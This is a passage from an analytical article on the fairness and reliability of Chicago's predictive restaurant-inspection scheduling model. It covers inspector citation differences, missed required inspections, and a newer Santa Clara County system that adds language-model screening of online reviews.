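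The third possibility is that the schedule treats racial groups almost equally. The data fit this, but they also fit a modest delay for Hispanic diners, because such comparisons have low statistical power. The racial gap is much smaller than the regional one, probably because the regions are racially mixed. Finding out whether the remaining gap is real would take better data on who eats where, for example from a survey at a sample of restaurants in the regions that fell behind.

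### What a critical violation measures

All these comparisons treat a citation for a critical violation as a sign of danger to diners. The model did not distinguish between the 14 kinds of critical violation. Kannan and colleagues report that inspectors cited the most common kind, food at the wrong temperature, in 9.3% of routine inspections, and rodents, insects or other animals in 0.2%.

Inspectors can also choose how to respond to a problem. One might issue a citation, while another might explain the rule and help the owner fix it on the spot. Singh and colleagues therefore warn that a low citation rate doesn't prove an inspector is missing hazards. They also think some restaurants with a clean report from a Brown inspector probably deserve more attention than many that a Purple inspector cited.

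Differences in how often inspectors issue citations weaken equal opportunity as a test of fairness, because the test includes only restaurants with a citation. Suppose a Purple and a Brown inspector each visit 100 equally dirty restaurants. The test would include about 41 of the Purple inspector's restaurants but only two or three of the Brown inspector's. If the Brown inspector is missing hazards, diners at the uncited restaurants remain at risk, and the test leaves them out. Changing the order of visits would not help them. The department would have to train inspectors to apply the same standard or rotate them between regions.

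Berger-Wolf and colleagues suggest estimating the probability that a restaurant would get a citation from a typical inspector, regardless of which inspector visits. They also suggest checking inspections against records of disease outbreaks, which don't depend on inspectors' judgement. Singh and colleagues cite research from the Seattle area in which restaurants with lower inspection scores had more outbreaks, but also research from Miami-Dade County that found no such relationship.

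The same weakness makes it hard to tell whether Chicago's model worked in practice. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that if the department caught violations earlier, inspections prompted by complaints should find fewer, or at least no more. But after 2015, citation rates rose in both routine and complaint inspections. Better-trained inspectors or a changing mix of restaurants could have caused the increase, and health department staff pointed to changes they had made after feedback from the state. A rising citation rate could also mean either that inspectors are finding more hazards or that restaurants are becoming less safe.

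Citations can also reinforce the ranking. Inspectors don't see a restaurant's risk score, but if the restaurant is near the top of the schedule, they may guess that its score is high and inspect it more strictly. Any resulting citation makes the model look accurate and raises the restaurant's score for the next round.

### Chicago's practice since 2015

The simulations include only inspections that took place, but Chicago did not carry out many of the inspections it was required to make. In 2015, only 43.9% of high-risk establishments, such as restaurants, received the two required routine inspections, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds Only 43.9% of Restaurants and Similar Establishments Received All Required*. The figures were 80.1% for medium-risk establishments, which needed one inspection that year, and 24.8% for low-risk establishments, which needed one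 every two years.

When a department can't make every visit, a low rank can mean no inspection instead of a late one. A fairness measure based on waiting times leaves out uninspected restaurants because they have no inspection date. Chicago could have long delays in one region and missed visits in another, and only the delays would affect the average wait. Such a department should also publish the share of required visits it completes in each region.

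The city has since changed some of the rules. In November 2016 it created a programme that lets low-risk establishments certify their own compliance (Chicago Board of Health, *Low-Risk Food Establishments*, 2016). In July 2018 it adopted a new food code, and the City of Chicago's *Understand Health Code Requirements for Food Establishments* now uses categories such as "priority violations". The published model predicts the old critical violations, so to use it under the new code the department would have to retrain it or match the old categories to the new ones.

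Kannan and colleagues recommended that the department stop using inspector groups as an input. The public code, last updated on GitHub on 15 April 2019, doesn't show whether the department did so. The city may still use the model, but outsiders can't use the code to check how it schedules inspections today.

### Newer scheduling systems

Recent work tries to update the ranking as new information arrives. Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, tested such a system on 9,505 routine inspections in Santa Clara County, California, from July 2024 to June 2026. A restaurant's risk t days after its last inspection is

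α(100 − last score)e^(−λt) + signal from new reviews

where α sets the weight of the last score and λ sets how quickly that weight fades.

Using inspection history alone, the system selected 30% of restaurants and found major violations after 261 days on average, compared with 330 days when inspectors visited every restaurant in order of time since its last inspection. But it caught only 49% of the violations, while the full schedule caught 90%. The 69-day improvement counts only the violations each schedule found, so it leaves out the delay at restaurants the system never selected. Still, a random 30% of visits would catch only roughly 27% of violations.

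The history term in the Santa Clara system also shrinks over time, so a restaurant drops in the ranking the longer it goes without an inspection. In Chicago's model, by contrast, more time since the last inspection raises the predicted risk. In the Santa Clara system, a restaurant with a good last score can never rank high on history alone, however much its kitchen deteriorates. Inspection history did not predict any of eight closures caused by vermin.

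Adding online reviews gave warning of seven of the eight, an average of 117 days ahead. A language model looked for safety problems in the reviews, and the system counted only reviews posted after the last inspection. The system also flagged three of the comparison restaurants. Bhat and colleagues cut this to two by usually giving a lone review less weight when the restaurant's last inspection score was good. These results show that reviews can help, but there were too few restaurants to show how often reviews would mislead a department.

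Reviews could also make the schedule less fair, since customers complain more about Asian restaurants than about others with the same inspection score. Giving less weight to a lone review protects owners against a single unfair complaint, but also makes an early inspection less likely in neighbourhoods where few people post reviews. Before adopting such a system, a department could rerun past schedules with and without the reviews. It could then compare how quickly violations are found and how many are missed in each region, and how often each type of restaurant gets an extra visit that finds nothing.
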